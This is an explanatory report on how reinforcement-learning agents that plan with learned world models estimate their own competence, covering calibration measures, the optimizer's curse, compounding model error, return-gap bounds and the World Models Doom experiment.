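# How far agents that plan with learned world models can judge their own competence

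## How an agent plans by imagining and how its competence is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also uses a world model, which predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. This report covers agents that learn this model from data. Such an agent can try actions in the model before, or instead of, trying them in the real environment. Each imagined run produces a score, so the agent always has an estimate of how well it will do, but only real trials can show whether that estimate is trustworthy.

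### The loop and the world model

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, used a simulated task called Pusher, in which a robot arm with two joints has to push a ball to a target. At each time step, the agent receives the state of the task, which in Pusher is 12 numbers describing the position and motion of the arm and the ball. It then picks an action, which in Pusher is one torque for each joint. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that the designer has set up to be high when the task is going well. For example, a simple reward could be 1 when the ball reaches the target and 0 at every other step. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions from what it observes.

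Reward often comes late, long after the push that earned it, so the agent aims at the total over time. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write this total, the return, as

$$J_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. Since chance usually plays some part in what happens, the agent tries to maximise the expected return. Many agents also learn a value function, or critic, which estimates that expectation from any given state.

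The agent learns its world model by ordinary supervised learning. It records the steps it takes (state, action, reward, next state) and fits a function that predicts the reward and next state from the state and action. When there are only a few possible states, counting is enough. If the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ ten times and landed in $s'$ seven times, the model gives $s'$ a probability of 0.7. When the state consists of 12 continuous numbers, the same state almost never recurs, so researchers fit a neural network that generalises between similar states.

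Moerland and colleagues define a model as "reversible access" to the workings of the environment. The agent can return to the same imagined state as often as it likes and try a different push each time, which it can't do with a real ball that has already rolled away. But to look twenty steps ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model as the next starting point, and small mistakes can add up until the imagined ball and the real one are in different places. A model with excellent one-step predictions may still predict poorly over many steps, so Moerland and colleagues doubt that one-step error is a good measure of a model meant for planning.

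### Planning on the spot and practising in the background

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) distinguishes decision-time planning, which an agent does when it has to act, from background planning, which improves a policy for later use.

Decision-time planning with a learned model usually takes the form of model predictive control. To control the arm, the planner proposes a batch of short torque sequences from the current state. It runs each sequence through the model, adds up the predicted rewards and picks the sequence with the highest total. It then executes only the first action, observes where the ball has actually gone, discards the rest of the plan and starts again. Because each plan is short and starts from a new observation, prediction errors have little time to grow, which makes the method more tolerant of them. PlaNet, a forerunner of the Dreamer agents, worked this way.

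The winning sequence's score is a forecast for a plan that the agent will drop after one step, and it covers only the planning horizon, which may end well before the task does. This limits its use for self-assessment, because a score that helps the agent choose the next torque can still be a poor predictor of whether the ball will arrive.

Background planning goes back to Dyna, which Sutton (1990) described in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* as a single process that works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. The paper showed results on a navigation task. Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design with the same basic idea that year, starting from recurrent neural networks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the two papers do not cite each other and share little vocabulary.

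In the simplest version, Dyna-Q, the agent keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimated returns for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each real step it nudges the matching entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here η sets the size of the update, and the bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one built from the reward just received plus the best estimate available from the next state. The agent also stores the step in its model. Before moving again, it picks some states and actions from its past, uses the model to predict what followed, and applies the same formula to the predictions. When the agent first reaches the goal, real experience has taught it only that the last square before the goal is good. The imagined steps extend that value backwards to other squares it has already visited, without the agent having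 to move.

Sutton calls learned world models "ofttimes incorrect" in the abstract of his 1991 paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. Dyna has some protection against their errors because it trains on real steps as well as imagined ones, which is why Murphy classes it as a hybrid. The later Dreamer agents train their policies on imagined trajectories. Such an agent raises its imagined return directly, and may do so partly by finding model errors that increase that return, which researchers call model exploitation. World models have also spread beyond robots and games, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their use in agents built on language models.

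### Competence, and an agent's estimates of it

The imagined return $J(\pi, \hat{M})$ is the expected return of policy π in the learned model, and the tested return $J(\pi, M_{\text{env}})$ is the return it collects in the environment where it has to perform. The return gap is the imagined return minus the tested return, so a positive gap means that the agent overestimates its own performance.

A small gap is good news, but an average return can hide how much the outcomes vary. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving doughnut truck that must reach its customer before a motorcycle gang intercepts it. The illustrative rewards are −100 for each step on the road, −1000 for being caught and +1000 for arriving. If we ignore discounting and assume that capture ends the run, a long safe route that takes ten steps and always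 gets through has a return of −1000 + 1000 = 0. A short route takes two steps, then gets through 60% of the time (a return of 800) and meets the gang 40% of the time (a return of −1200). Its average return is also 0, but a dispatcher would not consider the two routes equally good, because the short one fails 40% of the time.

Competence is therefore better understood as the whole distribution of real outcomes that a policy produces on a stated task from stated starting conditions. A robot arm that succeeds nine times in ten when the ball is close may succeed three times in ten when the ball is at the edge of its reach, so a single success rate for the arm depends on how often each starting position was tested. Israelsen and colleagues add the context (hardware, weather, road layout) and the evaluator's standard, since a truck can be competent at delivering goods but not at delivering them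 within the hour.

Someone also has to check the outcome itself. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, discuss a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a certain place. The gripper may close without securing the cup. Even if the robot completes every motion as planned, the cup may still be dirty, so a log of completed motions is not evidence that the cup is clean, and cleanliness needs a separate test.

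Acharya and colleagues define an agent's competency as "our belief in its performance", together with the outcomes expected from given starting conditions. Keeping the belief separate from the performance is safer, and Israelsen and colleagues do this by distinguishing perceived from actual competency. A self-assessment is then any estimate that the agent computes of its own competence. There are several kinds, which people easily confuse.

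The imagined return estimates the reward a policy or plan would collect if the environment behaved exactly as the model does. The main risk is that the environment will behave differently.

A value estimate is in the same units but needs no rollout, because the critic takes a state and estimates the discounted return from there on. This value depends on both how likely success is and how soon it comes, so it can't be read as a chance of success. Under the scheme that gives a reward of 1 when the ball arrives, with γ = 0.99, a perfect critic would output about 0.37 both for certain success in 100 steps and for a 37% chance of immediate success.

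A simulated success rate refers to a specific event. The agent runs its policy in the model many times from the given start, applies the success test to each imagined trajectory and reports the fraction that pass. Acharya and colleagues use 100 such runs to derive statements like "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". With 100 runs, the sampling error on a rate near 80% is about 4 percentage points. More runs reduce this sampling error, but they don't correct errors in the model, such as a wrong value for friction.

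Developers can also estimate the probability of success without simulation. They gather past attempts, label each as a success or a failure, and train a predictor that takes the starting state or a camera image and estimates how often similar attempts have succeeded. If they then retrain the policy, the predictor's estimates are still based on attempts made by the old one.

The last kind is a stated confidence, as when a language model writes that it is 90% sure it will finish a programming task. A model can state such a probability without having run a simulation or counted past attempts. Only a comparison with results can show whether it finishes about nine in ten of the tasks to which it assigns 90%.

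### Checking a forecast against trials

To check imagined returns and value estimates, an evaluator runs the same policy from the same starting conditions in the real task and compares the averages. The comparison is meaningful only if both averages use the same discounting. To check predicted probabilities of success, the evaluator records the forecast before each trial, scores the outcome as 1 for success or 0 for failure, and repeats this over many starting conditions that resemble the intended use. Acharya and colleagues did this for 1,000 starting conditions in Pusher.

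The usual summary of such pairs is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (f_n - o_n)^2$$

where $f_n$ is the forecast probability and $o_n$ the outcome. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose an agent forecasts an 80% chance of success on each of ten tasks and succeeds on five. Each success contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is (5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.34. An uninformed forecaster who put 50% on every task would score 0.25, so on this evidence the agent's forecasts are worse than uninformed ones. But ten trials is a small sample, and an agent with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed on five or fewer about 3% of the time.

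A little algebra shows where the 0.34 comes from. If the forecast is always $f$ and a fraction $p$ of the tasks succeed, the Brier score equals

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which here is 0.09 + 0.25. The 0.09 is the penalty for miscalibration, for saying 80% when the frequency was 50%. It vanishes when $f = p$, so a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by shading the number up or down, and for this reason statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The remaining 0.25 is what any constant forecast has to pay on these tasks, however well its number matches the frequency.

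To get below 0.25 the forecasts have to differ from task to task, and differ in the right direction. This is discrimination. A common measure of it is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Here are four ways of forecasting ten tasks of which five succeed:

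| Forecasts | Brier score | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.34 | No | 0.5 |
| 50% on every task | 0.25 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 80% on five tasks, of which four succeed; 20% on the other five, of which one succeeds | 0.16 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 95% on the five that succeed, 85% on the five that fail | 0.36 | No | 1.0 |

The 50% forecaster gives every task the base rate, the overall frequency of success. It is perfectly calibrated, since half the tasks given 50% succeeded, but it doesn't help an operator decide which five attempts to call off. The agent in the bottom row has the worst Brier score of the four and greatly overestimates its chances on the tasks it fails, yet an operator who noticed the pattern and cancelled everything below 90% would make no mistakes. Poor calibration with good discrimination can often be corrected by mapping the agent's forecasts onto observed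 frequencies. No such mapping can separate successes from failures when every task has the same forecast.

A reliability diagram groups forecasts into bins and plots each bin's observed success rate against its forecast probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In the Pusher diagram of Acharya and colleagues, a deterministic network produced points only at forecasts of 0 and 1, because it always imagines the same future from a given start and that future either succeeds or fails. Their preferred model, which samples varied futures and carries a memory of earlier steps, came closest to the diagonal. A forecaster that always gives the base rate also appears calibrated, as a single point on the diagonal, even though its forecasts don't distinguish one attempt from another, so the Brier score or the AUC should be reported as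 well.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent may estimate its chance of success at 60% for different reasons. Acharya and colleagues made one version of Pusher noisy by adding random disturbances to the arm's torques, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the allowed range. The resulting uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the environment and more data cannot remove it. If the joints were precise but the ball were heavier than any the agent had pushed before, its uncertainty about where the ball would stop would be epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data. A few dozen pushes might remove most of it.

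The distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. In another version of the task, Acharya and colleagues varied the arm's strength between 50% and 100% and hid the setting from the model. They classify the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric. Moerland and colleagues would classify it as partial observability, which they distinguish from true randomness because earlier observations can supply some of the information missing from the current one. For example, an agent can often tell whether its arm is weak by watching it respond to a few torques.

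The distinction matters for self-assessment because a model can capture randomness well and still give no indication of what it hasn't learned. A model trained on the noisy arm may learn the spread of outcomes accurately and give well-calibrated forecasts for balls like those in its data. With the heavier ball, it may still predict the same narrow spread, but around the wrong place. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only aleatoric uncertainty. They leave epistemic uncertainty, which they expect to matter most in situations unlike the training data, to later work.

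## Why a planner's forecast of its own success tends to run high

A world model learned from limited data makes some plans look better than they are and others look worse. The agent carries out the plan with the highest imagined return, or trains a policy to raise that return. Either way, it favours plans whose returns the model overestimates, so its forecast tends to be too high even if the model's errors would cancel out over all possible plans. The problem gets worse when predictions are fed back into the model, because errors accumulate, and when the policy moves towards states that the agent has rarely visited.

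### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose a planner compares several torque sequences for a robot arm, each of which would really earn a return of 50. Its score for each sequence has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, so no single score is biased. But the planner picks the sequence with the highest score, which averages about 65 among ten sequences, 75 among 100 and 82 among 1,000. Searching through more sequences therefore raises the forecast, while the actual return stays at 50. Even with ten sequences, the highest score is too high unless all ten errors are negative, which has a chance of about one in a thousand.

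*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to fall short of its estimate, even when the individual estimates are unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favors options whose value was overestimated. Similarly, a builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the costs.

The overestimate is largest when the plans are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their earlier figures for disappointment, meaning the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, in a choice among three options with errors that have a standard deviation of 1.

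| Distance between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When one plan is far better than the rest, it usually scores highest without a lucky error in its favor. But a planner's search often refines its best candidates until they are nearly the same, and then luck has more influence on which one scores highest.

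A planner can overestimate its success and still choose the best plan. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that if no estimate is off by more than ε, the planner picks the best option whenever that option's true value exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2ε. With errors of at most 10 points, the planner will always choose a plan whose true lead is 25 points, although its forecast for that plan may be 10 points too high.

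The inflation can build up over a series of decisions. A 2026 blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, describes this for decision trees. Adding up the estimates of the options chosen at each branch overstates the value of the whole tree, even though it is sensible to choose the option with the higher estimate each time. If a planner makes ten decisions, each between two equally good options whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, it overestimates each chosen option by 0.56 on average and the total by 5.6. Dyna-Q also chooses the highest estimate when it takes the maximum over the next actions, so it can carry the inflation backwards from state to state.

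The Bayesian reply is to correct the scores before believing them. Suppose the planner knows that the true values of plans like these average $m$ with a standard deviation of τ, and that its errors have a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed, its best estimate of a plan's value is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{score} - m)$$

With $m = 50$ and τ = σ = 10, a score of 82 shrinks to 66. If all plans are equally good, τ is 0 and every score shrinks to 50, their true value. When $m$, τ and σ are right, the corrected estimate is right on average, even for the plan with the highest score.

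Errors that all the plans share are harder to correct. If the model underestimates friction, the imagined ball rolls too far after every push, and every score might be 15 points too high. The spread of the scores doesn't reveal this, and a planner that took $m$ from the average score would shrink its estimates towards 65. Shared errors do weaken the selection effect, because only differences between plans can change the winner. If the errors still have a standard deviation of 10 but any two have a correlation of 0.75, the expected top score among 1,000 equal plans falls from 82 to 66. But the shared part of the error remains, and the planner needs results from the real task to find it.

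The argument also covers whole policies. Let π* be the best policy in the real environment and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest return in the model. By definition,

$$J(\hat\pi,\hat M) \ge J(\pi^*,\hat M) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi^*,M_{\text{env}}) \ge J(\hat\pi,M_{\text{env}})$$

If the model values the best policy, π*, correctly on average over all the data sets the agent might have collected, then a fully optimised policy's imagined return is on average at least as high as the best possible real return. The policy's own real return can't be higher than that, so the expected return gap is zero or positive. The average forecast can run low only if the model undervalues π* on average.

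### Predictions built on predictions

Selection inflates the forecast more when the errors are larger. If the standard deviation in the first example were 20 instead of 10, the highest of 100 scores would average 100 instead of 75. Large errors often come from long rollouts.

In *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie (2016) illustrated this with a small video game called Shooter. A spaceship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot costs 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in line with the target's bullseye earns another 10. The bullseyes move back and forth, but the model receives only the current image, so it can't determine which way a bullseye in the centre is heading. It can predict everything else perfectly.

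The agent could still score by hitting the targets anywhere, but this flaw leads to larger errors. A wrong guess about a bullseye produces an image that the real game would never show. The model then has to predict the next image from this one, which is unlike anything in its training data, and it makes further mistakes. With the model that had the lowest possible one-step error, the targets themselves started to disappear from the imagined game after a few steps.

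We can put a bound on how fast a model's imagined rollout drifts from reality. Suppose that at every step the model's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of 0.01, meaning 1% of the probability is on the wrong states. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the imagined and real distributions of states still overlap by at least $0.99^t$ after $t$ steps. This guarantees an overlap of 82% after 20 steps, but only 37% after 100 and 13% after 200.

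Talvitie's remedy, hallucinated replay, trains the model on its own mistakes by giving it an image that it generated and training it to predict the next image from the real game. In Shooter with moving bullseyes, this let the planner find a good policy where standard training failed completely. The method is unreliable when the environment is random. If a real coin lands heads and the imagined one lands tails, even a perfect model will learn from the training data that tails turn into heads.

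A planner's forecast tends to run high because the planner chooses among long rollouts with large errors, some of which raise the predicted score. On their own, compounding errors can also lower a forecast. In Shooter, for example, shooting would look less rewarding than it is if targets vanished from the model's rollouts.

### The case for short rollouts

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses short imagined rollouts rather than imagining a whole task from the beginning. MBPO repeatedly picks a state that the agent has really visited, runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from there, and adds the result to the policy's training data. Each rollout starts where the agent has data and stops before the model's errors have had long to grow.

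To choose $k$, the number of imagined steps in each rollout, Janner and colleagues derived a lower bound on the real return. Longer rollouts add model error, while shorter ones depend more on states that an older policy visited. The bound was highest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all. But the bound was based on the assumption that the model's accuracy falls steeply as the policy changes. When they measured this, they found that models trained on more data lost accuracy more slowly. With the measured rate, using some imagined steps was justified if the model was accurate enough.

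Experiments with MBPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agreed with this. The best schedule increased the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15 steps during training, though keeping it at 1 preserved much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but policies trained on them did worse, and at 500 steps the rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million.

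Short rollouts make better training data than long ones, but they are too short to forecast the return on a long task. MBPO's tasks last 1,000 steps, so with a 15-step rollout the critic has to estimate almost all of the return, and it learns from the same short rollouts. To get an imagined return for the full task, an evaluator still has to run the model for much longer than MBPO does in training.

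A single rollout length may also not be best everywhere, because a model can be reliable in one part of the state space and poor in another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is accurate and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

### How optimisation leads a policy away from its data

A model learns from the states that earlier policies visited. When the agent improves its policy, the new policy visits different states, where the model may be less accurate than it was on the old data. Researchers call this distribution shift. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the error bound with separate terms for the model's error on its data and for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

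The second term can dominate. Janner and colleagues' bound for full-length rollouts subtracts the following amount from the imagined return to get a guaranteed real return:

$$\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on the old policy's states and $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the action probabilities have changed. Let $r_{\max} = 1$ and γ = 0.99, so no return can exceed 100. If the model is perfect on the old states and the policy changes by 1% ($\epsilon_\pi = 0.01$), the formula gives 400. The bound is far too pessimistic to be a realistic estimate, but it shows that accuracy on old data can't by itself guarantee anything about a new policy.

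The optimiser moves the policy towards states where the model predicts a higher return. Some of those states are better, but others only look better because the model is wrong about them. Model exploitation therefore doesn't require the agent to recognise the model's errors. Ordinary optimisation will find them, as it did when an agent trained inside a learned copy of the game Doom.

An agent that keeps collecting real data can correct these overestimates. It visits the overrated states, receives less reward than predicted and updates the model. It is less likely to correct underestimates, because it tends to avoid states that look bad and so never learns that they are better than predicted. An agent that trains only on a fixed data set can't correct either kind of error.

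### An exact formula for the return gap

We can write the return gap as a sum of the model's errors. For a fixed policy π, let $V(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ in the real environment and $\hat V(s)$ the expected return in the model. Let $P$ and $\hat P$ be the real and learned probabilities of the next state. We assume for now that the agent knows the reward function, so every error comes from the dynamics.

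Both values begin with the same immediate reward, which cancels when we subtract:

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P}\,\hat V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\,V(s')\Big]$$

Now add and subtract $\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\,\hat V(s')$, the value that the model assigns to the real next state. Talvitie uses the same step in one of his proofs. Define

$$\delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P}\,\hat V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\,\hat V(s')$$

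The gap then splits into two parts:

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\delta(s,a)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim P}\big[\hat V(s') - V(s')\big]$$

The last part is the same gap one real step later, so we can expand it in the same way, and again at the step after that. Each expansion multiplies what remains by another γ, and the remainder vanishes. From the starting state we get

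$$\text{return gap} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s_t,a_t)\big] = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\delta(s,a)\big]$$

where the states $s_t$ come from running π in the real environment, and $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions that π really visits, with later steps discounted.

The quantity δ is the imagined value of the predicted next state minus the imagined value of the real one. It is zero if the model gets only the ball's colour wrong and colour has no effect on future reward, but large if the model predicts that the ball stays on the table when it would really roll off. The gap is positive when the model's predictions are too favourable on average along the policy's real path.

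The agent can't calculate this sum by imagination alone, because the sum depends on the states that the policy would visit in reality. Swapping $P$ and $\hat P$ gives another exact formula that averages over imagined states, but it weights the errors by the real value $V$, which the agent also doesn't know.

*Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of expansion to bound the gap by the average prediction error on the states the policy visits in the real environment, assuming that similar states have similar imagined values. To avoid collecting new data for every candidate policy, it uses states visited by a reference policy instead. This works only while the new policy stays close to the reference.

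### How little a small one-step error guarantees

The formula leads directly to a worst-case bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\hat V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. When a share ε of the probability is on the wrong next states, δ can be at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in size. Therefore

$$|\text{return gap}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is the simulation lemma for known rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99 on a scale where returns run from 0 to 100, so there is almost no guarantee about the forecasts of a model that is 99% right at every step. The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with γ = 0.9 the same one-step error gives a bound of 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 10.

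Lobel and Parr found that the standard bound exaggerates. It keeps charging for new mistakes after the imagined and real trajectories have already separated. Their version, which no one can improve without further assumptions, is

$$|\text{return gap}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

and gives about 49.7 in the same case. A simple example, which reverses the one they used in their proof, reaches this limit. Imagine a robot that earns 1 point per step while it stands and nothing after it falls. In reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but the model has it standing forever. The imagined return is 100 and the real return is about 50.3. At each standing step the model predicts a state worth 100 when the real average is 99, so δ is 1, and adding up these discounted errors gives the gap of 49.7.

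The improved bound still allows an agent to forecast twice the return it will get. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, the one-step error would have to be about 0.05%, where the two bounds almost agree.

### Errors in the reward model

Many agents also learn to predict reward. This adds a term to the formula, equal to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of predicted minus real reward over the states the policy visits in the real environment. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward model that overestimates reward by 0.05 at every step adds 5 to the imagined return.

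Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived a bound that keeps the two sources of error apart, for environments without randomness:

$$|\text{return gap}| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest one-step errors in reward and next state. The Lipschitz constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how much the next state, the reward and the chosen action can change when their inputs change slightly. When the dynamics, reward and policy are smoother, the same state error leads to smaller errors in all three.

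The result requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$. With γ = 0.99, the difference between two nearby trajectories can grow by at most about 1% per step. A robot about to lose its balance could easily break this condition, since a tiny difference in posture may decide whether it falls.

Timor and colleagues found that the bound held in all 525 simulated configurations they checked. In the closest cases, the actual gap came within about 0.1% of the bound, but in the median case the bound was about 65 times as large as the gap. A designer who subtracted the bound from every forecast as a safety margin would therefore reject many policies that work well.

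They also found that random reward errors with a mean of zero leave the policy's updates correct on average, and that more rollouts reduce the noise they add. Systematic reward errors can push the updates in the wrong direction however many rollouts the agent averages. Shared errors cause the same difficulty in plan selection.

Errors in dynamics and reward can also interact. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, returned to Shooter with a model that garbled the image when a bullet reached a target. The real game never produces such an image, so recordings of it contain no correct reward for that image. A reward function that is perfect on every real state could give it 20 points or none, which would change the imagined return, so testing the reward model on real recordings won't reveal the problem.

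### Why a more accurate model can plan worse

Developers usually train a world model to predict the next state accurately on recorded data. But the gap between the agent's forecast and its actual return depends on the model's errors in the states the new policy visits, weighted by how much each error changes the imagined value. A model can therefore improve on its training objective without improving the agent's plans or forecasts, a problem researchers call objective mismatch.

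*Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) gives an early example. In a game called Mini-Golf, the agent must hit a ball at the right moment so that a sliding cover is over a pit when the ball arrives. The models predicted each pixel from a patch of nearby pixels that was slightly too small to show whether the ball was about to bounce off a wall. At each step the planner ran 50 imagined rollouts of up to 80 steps for each available action.

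The agent did no better than one that acted at random when its models were trained only on real images. It played almost perfectly with models trained by hallucinated replay, even though these predicted the recorded data no better and in one case much worse. The models trained by hallucinated replay had learned to recover from their own mistakes, which the standard accuracy measure doesn't test. The advantage depended on the model being flawed. When Talvitie enlarged the patches so that perfect prediction was possible, hallucinated replay gave lower accuracy and slower progress at first.

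Luo and colleagues suggested measuring a model's error by the difference in value between the predicted and real next states, which is much closer to δ. But the agent has to learn those values too, so a mistaken value function can hide an important error or exaggerate a trivial one.

### When the forecast runs low

The gap formula can also give a negative result. If the model in the robot example predicted a 1% chance of falling when the real robot never fell, the imagined return would be about 50 and the real return 100. The model may overestimate or underestimate the return of a policy that was chosen without it, because that policy was not selected for scoring well in the model.

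In MBPO, imagined returns tended to *underestimate* real returns across the tasks tested. The two were highly correlated on Hopper, and Janner and colleagues concluded that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough. This fits the selection argument, because MBPO never chooses a policy by its full-length imagined return, so selection should inflate that return less. Growing errors could then lower it, for example if the imagined robot stumbles where the real one would not. Janner and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

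Replanning can also make a forecast too low. In model predictive control, the agent scores a whole plan but carries out only the first step before planning again. If a push sends a ball slightly off course, the agent can correct it, so the real result may be better than the original plan's score. Some designers deliberately lower the forecast by subtracting a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.

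## An agent trained inside a learned copy of Doom

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a scenario from the video game Doom by having it practise only in a learned copy of the game. They then compared its scores in the copy with its scores in the real game, at five levels of randomness in the copy. At the two lowest levels, the agent's score in the copy was more than ten times its real score, while at a higher level it was lower than its real score.

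### Building the learned game

The scenario, Take Cover, puts the player in a room with monsters that throw fireballs from the opposite wall. The player can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives. A game stops after 2,100 steps, about a minute. An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive games.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They used the frames from these games to train a variational autoencoder, which compresses each 64-by-64-pixel colour image from 12,288 numbers to 64 and can roughly redraw the image from them.

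Next they trained a predictor, a recurrent neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It uses the current code, the action and its memory to predict the next code and the probability that the player dies. A monster may or may not fire, and the average of those two futures would match neither. The network therefore outputs a mixture of five bell curves, each with its own weight, and the program draws the next code at random from it.

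Feeding each sampled code back into the predictor produces a complete game. The agent acts, the predictor supplies the next code, and the game ends when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50%. The agent sees only codes, so the program doesn't have to render any images.

The last part is the controller, which chooses the actions. It multiplies each of its 1,088 inputs by a weight, adds the results and squashes the total to between −1 and 1. The lowest third of that range means left, the middle third stay and the highest third right. Ha and Schmidhuber found the weights with an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. In each generation, 64 controllers with different weights played 16 games each in the learned model, and the method shifted the next generation towards the weights that had survived longest. In *world models experiments* (2018), a guide to reproducing the work, Ha writes that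 200 generations are enough for decent results. That comes to about 205,000 imagined games, and none of the scores came from the real game.

### Imagined and tested scores

The temperature sets how random the draws from the predictor are. A temperature of 1 leaves its probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most likely outcomes, and higher values make unlikely outcomes more common. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. Both scores count steps without discounting, so the return gap is the difference between them.

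| Temperature | Imagined score | Tested score | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |

The figures after ± show how much scores vary from game to game, and the averages are more precise than those figures. Over 100 games, the tested average at a temperature of 1.15 has a standard error of about 56 steps.

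The agent trained at a temperature of 0.10 had the highest imagined score but did no better than a random policy in the real game. It survived 17 fewer steps on average, a difference that chance could easily produce. Its imagined scores varied very little. Their average of 2086 and spread of 140 are what we would get if 99 games ran to the limit and one ended at about step 700. Someone who took a narrow spread as a sign of reliability would have trusted this forecast more than the one at 1.15, where imagined scores varied about four times as much.

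At a temperature of 1.15, the agent underestimated itself. The evidence is weaker than for the large overestimates, because the gap of 174 steps is only a little over two standard errors if both averages come from 100 games. But Ha and Schmidhuber also ran this agent through 1,024 imagined games, and its average of 959 steps was still well below the 1,092 it averaged in the real game. At 1.30, the gap of 21 steps is too small to distinguish from zero.

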